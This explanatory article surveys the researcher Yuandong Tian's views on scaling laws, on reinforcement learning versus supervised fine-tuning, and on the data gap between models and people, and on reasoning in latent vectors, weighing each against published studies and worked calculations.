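# Yuandong Tian's public comments on scaling, reasoning models and the limits of data

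## Who is Yuandong Tian, and what was on record before the reasoning models?

Yuandong Tian is a machine-learning researcher who spent more than ten years at Facebook, later Meta, and became a research scientist director in FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research laboratory. His papers cover game-playing programs, planning, making large language models more efficient to run, and the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Since Meta laid him off in October 2025, Tian has argued in public against relying on scaling, the strategy of improving AI mainly through larger models, more data and more computing power. He says that scaling laws describe a "pessimistic future", that language models need far more data than people do, and that reinforcement learning helps because it changes the data a model learns from.

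Most of the detailed versions of these arguments date from October 2025 or later. There is little public evidence of what Tian thought in 2023 and early 2024, so it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind.

### From Go to Llama 4

Tian finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 2013 and worked on Google's self-driving car team in 2013 and 2014, according to an unofficial mirror of his homepage. He joined Facebook in 2015, and his early project there was a program for the board game Go, which he had hardly played. Synced's *Meet Yuandong Tian* (2017) recounts that ten months later the program, Darkfmcts3, came second at the 2016 UEC Cup in Tokyo, against established programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone.

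He went on to lead ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaZero that, by the homepage's account, beat professional players while running on a single graphics processor. AlphaZero-style programs learn by playing against themselves. Each game becomes training data, and the games get better as the program does, so the supply of useful examples doesn't depend on how many games humans have recorded. (This works neatly in Go because the rules settle who won.)

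Tian also did more theoretical work alongside his research on games. In a 2021 paper, he, Xinlei Chen and Surya Ganguli studied why certain image-learning methods work. These methods train a network to give matching outputs for two altered views of the same picture. The network could do this trivially by giving the same output for every picture, and they analysed the training process to explain why it doesn't. The paper earned an honorable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICML, a machine-learning conference. In much of his later theoretical work, Tian likewise takes a method that already works, simplifies it until the mathematics is tractable, and follows how training changes the weights.

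In January 2025 Tian moved to Meta's effort to build Llama 4, its next family of language models, and co-led the reasoning work. On 22 October 2025 Meta confirmed that it was cutting more than 600 people from its AI teams. The cuts affected the older research unit and the product and infrastructure teams, but not the new TBD Lab, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). Meta was still recruiting AI staff at the time, as Nusca reported in Fortune's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* (2025). Tian was among those laid off, and in 2026 he co-founded a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence.

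As a research director at a company spending heavily on large models, Tian had reasons to be discreet about whether they were the right approach. After the layoff he had fewer such reasons, and interviewers had a news story to ask about. From 2026 he also had a commercial interest in there being a better route than scale. None of this counts against his arguments, but it makes the burst of criticism that started in October 2025 weak evidence that his opinions started then too.

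### The terms of the argument

A language model handles text as tokens. In the University of Washington slides *Large Language Models*, Li describes these as words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct answer is the next token in the text, so the supply of text matters a great deal.

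A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many such training runs. They train models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure each one's prediction error, and find that the error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data or computing power grow. A laboratory can use the curve to estimate how good a large model will be before training it. The curve also flattens. Cutting the error by a given proportion means multiplying the inputs by roughly the same factor each time, so each cut requires a larger increase in inputs than the one before. A scaling law covers only one family of training recipes, and a better recipe can shift the curve. There is also no simple relationship between a drop in prediction error and a gain in ability.

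Pre-training is followed by shorter stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. For a mathematics problem, SFT would show the model a worked solution, which it learns to reproduce token by token. With RL, the model might write a dozen solutions, of which three reach the right answer, and training would make solutions like those three more likely.

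Reasoning models are language models trained largely by RL to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anything Tian said up to mid-2024 therefore predates these models, which his later comments are largely about.

### Where Tian speaks, and how far to trust each source

Tian posts on X as @tydsh and writes longer pieces in Chinese on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Both are good evidence of his own wording. His X posts are dated but rarely have room for a full argument, which he can make on Zhihu. However, he can revise Zhihu essays after publication, and English readers have to rely on a translation. Some of his writing is also reported second-hand, as when the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI covered his essay looking back over 2025 in January 2026. That report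 is good evidence of the essay's subjects and main claims, but less reliable on its emphasis and qualifications.

The long Chinese-language interviews contain most of Tian's reasoning, but they also lose the most detail before reaching a reader. A recording becomes an edited transcript, then perhaps a translation, then a news story. One example is the November 2025 conversation with the channel Silicon Valley 101. The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher*, a South China Morning Post story, describes Tian as "casting doubt on traditional scaling laws". That could mean that the fitted curves are wrong, that they will soon stop holding, or that they are right but describe an unattractive way to make progress. The phrase "pessimistic future" suggests the third interpretation. Evidence that the curves still hold would count heavily against the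 first two interpretations but hardly at all against the third.

Summaries are even weaker evidence. PodDeck, a site of podcast digests, has an entry on an interview Tian gave after the layoff. According to its short description, Tian offered judgements on scaling laws and on RL versus SFT, but the description doesn't include them, so it establishes little more than that these subjects came up.

Papers, by contrast, make exact claims, their dates are easy to check in bibliographies such as dblp, and readers can test the results. But a theorem is only guaranteed to hold under its stated assumptions, and a co-author has not necessarily endorsed a general opinion about where AI should go. Of the papers, the single-author theory ones are probably closest to Tian's own voice.

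### Direct statements from 2023 to mid-2024

Tian's homepage lists fourteen talks and guest lectures between January 2023 and July 2024, at places including Berkeley, Stanford and Caltech. Listed subjects include optimisation, writing long stories with language models, running models efficiently on long texts, and understanding how language models work. None of the fourteen descriptions mentions scaling laws or a shortage of data. The term "scaling laws" first appears in the description of a November 2025 talk at MIT, on Tian's own theory of how such laws arise. This is at best weak evidence that the earlier talks left out scaling, since many entries give little more than a venue and an hour-long lecture can easily touch on a subject that its description omits.

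The *Episode Archive* of 硅谷101 (Silicon Valley 101) lists a 54-minute conversation with Tian on 28 March 2024 about how the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had changed the world, and about the ambition to build artificial general intelligence. The tags include Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and "synthetic data", meaning training data that a model or program produces, so the subject of data very likely came up. The entry has no transcript, and we can't tell from the tags whether Tian thought there was a shortage of data or whether he thought synthetic data would relieve it. According to the episode's one-line description, all of his research answers a single question: how do neural networks work?

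Tian's clearest statement in his own words is on that same question. In July 2024, less than two months before o1's release, he gave an invited talk at an ICML workshop on the theory of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the abstract, published as Tian (2024), *Understanding Foundation Models via the Lens of Training Dynamics*, he writes that the mechanisms of these models "remain poorly understood" and criticizes most studies for treating them as black boxes. He proposes studying training dynamics, or how a network's weights change as it learns.

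That criticism of the field is different from the criticism of 2025. Someone can believe that nobody understands why large models work and still expect larger ones to work better, as many researchers did in 2024.

### What Tian was working on

*Scan and Snap* (2023), one of Tian's theory papers on training dynamics, analyses how a transformer with a single attention layer learns to predict the next token. Tian wrote it with Yiping Wang, Beidi Chen and Simon Du. Attention determines how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. In the paper's setting, this weight starts out evenly spread and shifts in a definite order during training.

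Suppose that some training passages end in "checkmate" and others in "goal". The word "the" appears in both kinds of passage, so it doesn't help tell them apart, while "bishop" appears almost only before "checkmate". Training shifts attention from "the" to "bishop". Among the distinctive words, it then reduces the weight of those that seldom occur with the passage's final token, starting with the rarest pairings. This is the "scan". The paper proves that the process slows sharply before a single word holds all the attention, leaving a nearly fixed combination of words, the "snap". The proof assumes long inputs, no information about word order, and an output layer that learns faster than the attention layer, all of which are large simplifications.

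*JoMA* (ICLR 2024), by the same group with Zhenyu Zhang, extended the analysis to multilayer transformers. It found that when the network includes nonlinear layers, attention first concentrates on the most informative tokens and later spreads out again to include less informative ones.

These results concern data in that the statistics of the training text determine what the attention layer picks out. They don't cover how much text a model should need, or how a model's needs compare with a person's, so *Scan and Snap* contains no argument connecting them to Tian's later complaints about data.

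The long-context papers are more practical. A language model's context window is the longest stretch of text it can handle at once, and models tend to break down beyond the lengths they trained on. The 2023 paper on Position Interpolation, by Shouyuan Chen, Sherman Wong, Liangjian Chen and Tian, describes a way to extend the window with little extra training. The original LLaMA models had trained on positions up to 2,048, and their attention scores can go badly wrong when a token is at position 8,000. Position Interpolation scales the positions down to fit the trained range. To quadruple the window to 8,192 tokens, it divides every position by four, so that position 8,000 becomes 2,000. Neighbouring tokens are then a quarter of a step apart, which is unfamiliar to the model but far less disruptive, and a short round of further training lets it adjust. The paper reports extending LLaMA's window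 to 32,768 tokens this way, with at most 1,000 training steps.

Two related papers dealt with memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so the store keeps growing. H2O (2023) discards most of it, keeping the recent tokens and the few older ones that have received the most attention so far. StreamingLLM (ICLR 2024) is based on the observation that a model's output collapses if the store drops the very first tokens of a text, even when those tokens are unimportant. This happens because attention weights must add up to one, and trained models tend to put the excess on the opening tokens. Keeping about four of them, plus a window of recent text, lets a model run stably over millions of tokens, although it still loses the text that falls outside the window.

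Neither these efficiency papers nor Tian's work on models with fewer than a billion parameters shows that he had early doubts about scale. A laboratory that wants to train and serve the biggest possible models has good reason to cut their memory use, so the work is at least as consistent with believing in scaling as with doubting it. H2O also has twelve authors, of whom Tian is the eighth, so it is weak evidence of his own views.

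### What this means for claims of a shift

There is no known dated post, Zhihu answer, talk or interview from 2023 to mid-2024 in which Tian gives a view on scaling laws or the limits of data. There is therefore no public evidence of his earlier view to support either the claim that he once favoured scaling and later turned against it, or the claim that he doubted it all along and only began saying so after he left Meta. Posts on X and answers on Zhihu are hard to search by date, so a relevant remark may well exist.

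Better evidence of a shift would have to come from comparing statements Tian made after mid-2024, or from his own later account of what he used to think. Such an account would be somewhat less reliable, because people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. The March 2024 recording would be stronger evidence than either. Silicon Valley 101 interviewed Tian again in November 2025, about twenty months later and on overlapping subjects, so the two interviews are about as close to a before-and-after comparison as the public evidence offers.

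## What does Tian think reinforcement learning and reasoning models add?

Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, language models mostly answered hard questions after brief working. o1 wrote out a long chain of thought first. In a sample OpenAI published with the model, it starts solving a cipher by counting the letters in the coded phrase and in its solution. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI figures that Coinlive reposted. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also reported that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning during training and with more thinking time per question.

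DeepSeek showed the rest of the field how to do it with R1. It trained one version, R1-Zero, from a pre-trained model without worked solutions, rewarding it when its final answer was right. According to Nature Asia, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, against 79.8% for the full R1, which also had some training under human supervision. Imitating people therefore seemed to matter much less than most researchers had assumed, at least once pre-training was done.

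If Tian posted immediate reactions to the two releases on X or Zhihu, they are hard to find. His papers from those months are better evidence of his views, and they are mostly about shortening the chain of thought or having models reason without words. He later explained why he thinks RL works, in the November 2025 interview with Silicon Valley 101.

### Reinforcement learning as a way to collect data

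In that interview Tian describes RL as active learning. The model searches for solutions and trains on its own attempts, which gives it better data than passively reading examples that somebody else chose. On this view, RL beats SFT mainly because it changes the data distribution (which solutions the model trains on, and how often), and less because it uses a different training objective.

Take the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" Suppose a model makes four attempts:

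- It adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 and answers 53, forgetting that some numbers are in both groups.
- It subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 and answers 47.
- It notices that every block of 15 numbers contains 7 that qualify, counts 42 up to 90 and 5 more up to 100, and answers 47.
- It remembers to subtract the overlap but miscounts it as 5, and answers 48.

A checker that has only the correct answer, 47, gives the second and third attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0. A common form of RL compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.5. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch, so the training data changes with the model, much as it did when Tian's Go program played itself.

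The textbook solution that SFT would use is correct, but it may include steps this model would rarely take on its own. It also doesn't specifically address the model's repeated failure to account for the overlap.

Tian's claim can be stated fairly precisely in mathematical terms. SFT follows the gradient of log p(solution), where p is the probability the model assigns to a solution, averaged over solutions that someone else wrote. The simplest RL multiplies that gradient by the reward and averages over solutions that the model wrote. If the reward is 1 or 0, wrong attempts contribute nothing, so this RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, and the two methods differ only in where the solutions come from. Most practical RL also lowers the probability of wrong attempts, so its objective still differs somewhat from SFT's.

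### Is it the data or the objective?

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), by Tianzhe Chu, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues. They started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some SFT, trained it further with either SFT or RL, and then tested it on two tasks with changed rules. One task was to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigation, and the directions changed from compass points to left and right.

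| Text-only task under the changed rules | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

This is striking evidence that RL generalizes better than SFT on expert answers, but it doesn't show why. The RL and SFT runs differed in both data and objective, and the model also got feedback from a checker over several turns. Testing Tian's explanation requires varying either the data or the objective while holding the other fixed.

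Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal came close to doing this in *RL's Razor* (2025). They compared methods that learn from the model's own attempts with methods that learn from a fixed dataset, each with and without a penalty for wrong answers. They measured how much of its older abilities a model lost while learning a new task. Models that learned from their own attempts lost less, with or without the penalty, and the penalty alone did little to prevent the loss. Tian's account predicts this result, although the study measured forgetting rather than reasoning.

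In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Wei Xiong and colleagues applied the simple method from the earlier example to reasoning. They sampled several solutions, discarded the wrong ones, and trained the model on the rest. This came close to full RL on mathematics problems. The model learned faster at first but later fell behind, because a model trained only on its correct solutions soon stops trying varied approaches. So the data seems to account for most of the gain, and RL's penalty on wrong attempts seems to help mainly by keeping later data varied.

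In *The Path Not Taken* (November 2025), Tian, Hanqing Zhu and others studied what this does inside the network. They found that RL largely preserves a weight matrix's principal directions, the ones along which it stretches its inputs most, while SFT tends to rewrite them. Part of their explanation is that a model learning from its own outputs makes small corrections to things it already does, whereas learning from an unfamiliar textbook solution requires a bigger change.

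The objective still matters somewhat. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL recipes. Many design choices affected only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but the choice of loss function changed the ceiling itself. A strong version of Tian's claim, that the objective hardly matters, is therefore probably wrong.

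### Can RL teach a model something it never gets right?

If all four attempts at the problem had failed, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from them. RL can only reinforce things the model sometimes does. This led to a dispute in 2025 over whether RL gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a base model, which has only had pre-training, solves a problem 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 2% but its pass@256 is over 99%. The RL-trained models did much better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into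 the tens or hundreds. RL had made the good solutions common but displaced some rare ones that also worked.

The first of two main replies, from Xumeng Wen and colleagues, is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the RL-trained models still did better than the base models. The second reply, NVIDIA's *ProRL* (May 2025), trained a model for much longer, over 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. This is direct evidence that RL can extend what a model can do, and short runs on familiar mathematics problems may just be a poor test of this.

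Other results make a lot of those familiar gains look like retrieval. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B *random* rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards can't select better solutions, so better data can't explain most of that improvement. (The trick didn't carry over to the Llama and Olmo models they tried.)

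A study from October 2026 got a similar result without any training. Sophie Wang, Amil Dravid and colleagues had Olmo-3-7B, a base model, start every answer to MATH-500 problems with the same two tokens: a full stop with a line break, then "Okay". 杨 (2026) reports in *00后硕士揭开AI推理“黑科技”* that the model's accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, against 75% for the RL-trained version. The researchers found this opening by searching among short beginnings that the model was already fairly likely to produce and comparing how consistent its answers were after each. For Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright,". Reasoning models often begin this way, so the base models had probably read similar text in pre-training.

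This fits poorly with the idea that RL helps because its data is richer. On MATH-500, at least, much of what RL taught Olmo seems to be how to start an answer. That fits better with the more modest idea that RL changes which of its existing behaviours a model uses. It remains unclear how much RL adds on problems that no opening would be enough to solve.

Tian's own view in 2026 seems to be that RL depends on the pre-training that comes before it. 虎嗅's *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026), a transcript of his second interview with Silicon Valley 101, opens with a summary that is not in Tian's words. It covers his comments on Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. According to the summary, the company wants to rely purely on RL, without large language models, and pre-training limits how far that approach can go. This is slightly odd, because the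 company does "No pre-training", according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The summary most likely means that RL without a pre-trained base has too little to start from.

The contrast with Go shows why that might be so. Two programs playing random legal moves will still finish a game, and one of them will win, so they have something to learn from at the start. A language model choosing at random from 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 ways to write a ten-token answer, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Pre-training gets the model to the point where its attempts are sometimes right. This argument about language models doesn't rule out the approach Silver favors, in which systems learn from their own experience, beginning with basic motor skills, because early rewards may be much easier to get there.

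### What the data costs

Even if the model's own attempts make better training data, it has to generate them, and that takes a lot of computing power. Zelin Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how the returns behave by running RL on mathematics problems with the whole Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A model's error rate fell as a power law in computing power or data:

log(error) = −k(N) · log(X) + E(N)

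Here X is the amount of compute or data, N is the model's size, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is how quickly the model learns. Bigger models had a larger k, so they learned more from the same amount of RL, but k levelled off as size increased.

They also found that, with a limited set of good problems, final performance depended mostly on the number of training steps and hardly on whether the problems were new. Tian's account explains this, since the model writes new solutions each time it returns to a problem. A small set of problems can therefore support a lot of RL training, which is attractive to someone who worries about running out of data. However, the study covers one subject and one model family, the same family in which random rewards worked so well.

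Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic about how much compute RL requires. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI released with o1, one showing accuracy against RL training compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses to think. In both, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, but the gain was about half as large for RL. An improvement that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL training compute.

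This rough estimate comes from the slopes of published charts for an early reasoning model on one benchmark, and a better RL recipe would change it. Still, there is good reason to expect RL to need a lot of compute. In pre-training, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. This doesn't contradict Tian, because a bit about the model's own mistakes may be far more useful than a bit about the next word of a web page. But it means RL eases a shortage of data by using more compute, so it doesn't obviously escape the economics of scaling that he dislikes.

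### From search traces to reasoning without words

Tian had worked on models that learn from their own attempts before o1 appeared. Searchformer (February 2024), which he wrote with Lucas Lehnert and others at Meta, began by training a transformer to imitate both the search steps and the final plans of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. The researchers then had the model produce many searches for each puzzle, kept the shorter ones that still ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on those. It found an optimal plan for 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles (in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse), with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A*. The model was trained by ordinary imitation throughout, so the improvement over A* came from the data.

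Dualformer (October 2024) trained a model on search traces with random parts missing, so that the model could either write out its search or skip to the answer. On unseen 30-by-30 mazes, it found the best route 97.6% of the time when it wrote out its search and 80% when it didn't. A model trained only on answers did so 30% of the time. Training on some of the reasoning evidently helps a model even when it later writes none.

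Coconut, first posted in December 2024, goes further and replaces written steps with vectors. Its name is short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a transformer's last layer produces a vector, which the model turns into probabilities for the next token. It then picks one token to feed back in, which loses most of the other information in the vector. Coconut instead feeds the vector back in as the next input. After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model returns to words and gives its answer.

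Nobody has examples of correct latent steps to train on, so the model first learns from full written chains of thought. Training then replaces the written steps one at a time with one or two vectors, starting with the first step. At each stage, the model learns to produce the remaining text correctly, and the vectors are adjusted only to improve that text.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On ProsQA, where the model must follow linked statements like "every wumpus is a yumpus" to decide what something is, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. Coconut used about 14 tokens and latent steps per problem, while written reasoning used 49 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, written reasoning scored higher, at 42.9% to Coconut's 34.1%, but used three times as many tokens.

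Hao et al. (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, suggest that Coconut does better on the logic problems because a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written chain commits to one too early. Their control experiment casts some doubt on that. A model trained with the same staged removal of written steps, but without latent vectors to replace them, scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so the staged training seems to account for nearly all of the improvement there. The vectors made more difference on GSM8K, where the control scored only 21.6%.

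The theory is stronger. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which Tian co-wrote, deals with the problem of finding whether a route leads from one point to another in a graph of points connected by one-way arrows. Suppose that arrows lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to F. A written search for F might go from A to B to D, hit a dead end, and have to back up. In the latent version, each point has its own direction in vector space, and the first thought is just A. At each step, the network's attention finds every arrow that starts at a point already in the thought and adds the points at the other ends, so it explores every branch in parallel. The thought becomes a blend of A, B and C, then of A through E, and after three steps it includes F.

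They prove that a two-layer transformer can do this in D latent steps, where D is the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between its points), if the vectors are wide enough to keep all the points distinguishable. For fixed-depth transformers that reason in written tokens, the best known method takes on the order of n² steps for n points, though a quicker one may exist. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that training finds them comes from experiments, where the blended thoughts appeared in trained models even though the training did not direct them to explore several routes.

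Theoretical work is beginning to show what training can find. 机器之心's *AI真能学会心算？* (2026) covers a related method in which a model does its intermediate steps internally and outputs only the answer. It reports that Yixiao Huang and colleagues, including two of Tian's co-authors on the superposition paper, proved that a transformer can learn to match written reasoning with this method from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

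Results on harder mathematics are mixed. Researchers who revisited Coconut in November 2025 found it very sensitive to design choices, and even with RL, their latent models performed worse than models that reasoned in words. A different method from October 2025 matched ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K with reasoning chains up to four times shorter.

By March 2026 Tian apparently expected more than that. *The Coming AI Flood* (2026), an unsigned summary of an interview he gave to Silicon Valley Vector, describes future agents that reason in vectors, hold many paths of thought in a "quantum-like superposition", and are ten times more efficient as a result. The superposition idea comes directly from his research. The summary gives no basis for the tenfold figure, which is well above the three- or fourfold savings in these experiments, so it is best treated as a forecast. Latent reasoning would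 also leave overseers less text to read, and Turing Post considers it much harder to inspect.

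## Why does Tian call scaling laws a pessimistic future, and has that held up?

Tian called scaling laws a pessimistic future in the Silicon Valley 101 interview, released on 12 November 2025, three weeks after the Meta layoffs. He argues that under a scaling law, computing power, data and electricity must grow exponentially for a model to improve in roughly equal steps. If the field relies on scale to reach much more capable AI, he says, it will exhaust the world's resources first, so it needs better methods. He concedes that even if models stopped improving, people would have years of useful applications to build with the existing ones.

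So Tian can hold this view and still think AI is very valuable. People can read his argument as saying that progress will soon plateau, that scale alone is a very expensive way to improve AI, or that better methods will matter more than bigger models. The following year brought strong evidence against a plateau. The evidence mostly supports Tian on cost and, with a large qualification, on methods.

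The wording has also become less precise in retelling. By June 2026, the programme itself gave the line as "LLMs are a pessimistic future", a much broader claim, when introducing its second interview (in the transcript carried by 虎嗅).

### How steep is the curve?

The usual form of the law is

L(C) − L∞ = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the model's prediction error, or loss, and C is the training compute. L∞ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. The left-hand side is the reducible loss, the part above the floor. *大模型 Scaling Law 与后 Scaling Law 时代的应对策略*, a Chinese-language explainer of why people call the law pessimistic, puts α between 0.05 and 0.1.

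With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. These results are very sensitive to α:

| α | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000 times |
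| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times |

The value 0.05 is close to what Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020, but they fitted their curve without a floor. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper included one, and its formula implies an α of about 0.15. The million-fold figure is therefore at the gloomy end of the range. (The two fits disagree less than the table suggests, because halving only the part above the floor changes the total loss by much less than half.)

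"Exponential inputs for linear gains" is a fair description, and if anything it slightly understates the compute needed. With α = 0.05, cutting the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 8 times the compute. Getting from 0.9 to 0.8 then takes about 11 times the compute used to reach 0.9, and getting from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 14 times the compute used to reach 0.8.

Data-centre costs help test the claim about the world's resources. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build. Making it a thousand times bigger, at the same prices and efficiency, would cost $38 trillion and require over a quarter of the world's electricity. At α = 0.05, that would cut the reducible loss by 29%. Chips do get more efficient, so the true cost would be lower, but Tian seems clearly right that nobody could rely on scale alone for long. The weakness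 in his argument is that it assumes scale alone, when no leading laboratory keeps its methods fixed while it scales.

### Ten billion tokens against thirty trillion

Tian also estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime and that a model is trained on 10 to 30 trillion, which is 1,000 to 3,000 times as many.

The human figure looks too high for language. Over 80 years, 10 billion tokens is about 340,000 a day. At three quarters of a word per token, a person would have to read around 270 words every waking minute for life, which is a brisk pace. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. At that rate, a person would take in roughly 1 billion tokens over a lifetime.

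| Human intake of language | Gap to 10 trillion tokens | Gap to 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens in a lifetime (Tian) | 1,000 times | 3,000 times |
| 1 billion in a lifetime (at Patel's rate) | 10,000 times | 30,000 times |
| 200 million by adulthood (Patel) | 50,000 times | 150,000 times |

So if Tian made an error, he understated his own case. Patel also thinks frontier models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would bring the gap close to a million.

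One objection is that people also learn from seeing, touching and moving. Patel estimates that counting this would raise a person's intake by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 100 times as much data as a person. He replies that blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else, so sensory data can't be what makes people smart. This shows that people can do without any one sense, but it is only partly convincing because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around. His driving example is stronger. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even with 16 years of physical experience added, that is a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed.

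Another objection is that evolution did the pre-training. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters, since it is about 3 gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found a good learning procedure, and each brain still has to do the learning. That would support Tian, because it would mean that a much better learning procedure exists and AI researchers haven't found it. The objection also doesn't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill, when an educated person can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

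The objection with the most mathematics behind it is that bigger models learn more from each token, so scale itself might close the gap. The Chinchilla formula limits how far that can go:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the floor. The fitted exponents are about a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. When a laboratory splits its compute optimally between size and data, the size term is b/a, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. It could therefore use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. If the gap in data between models and people is 1,000-fold or more, no model size closes it with this recipe. This calculation is probably the best support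 for the data half of Tian's argument.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar case two weeks after Tian. *Ilya Sutskever Says AI's 'Scaling Era' is Ending* (Zhang, 2025) quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and reports his view that the era of progress through scaling is ending. Sutskever had a company built around finding an alternative to scaling, as Tian did a few months later.

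Still, the gap may not matter much in practice. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be hopeless, as Patel points out, but a model has to do it only once and can then use what it learned in billions of sessions. Even inefficient training can therefore be well worth doing. The gap should matter most in work that keeps producing problems unlike anything in the training data.

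### What a lower loss is worth

Diminishing returns were part of the scaling laws from the start, and laboratories spent billions knowing this. They bet that small drops in loss would be worth a lot. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" while accepting that algorithms and data are also crucial.

One plausible mechanism for this is that a model's average loss can fall smoothly while its ability on a particular task jumps. In a September 2026 debate reported by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten compared these jumps to phase transitions. He said that in RL, a model might go from passing a task 0.5% of the time to 90% of the time, and that averaging over dozens of tasks hides the jumps.

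This makes "linear gains" ambiguous, because the gains are linear only on some chosen scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. A small gain on a benchmark can be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. Without such a scale, Tian's curve shows how many more resources the next drop in loss will require, but very little about whether the drop is useful enough to justify them.

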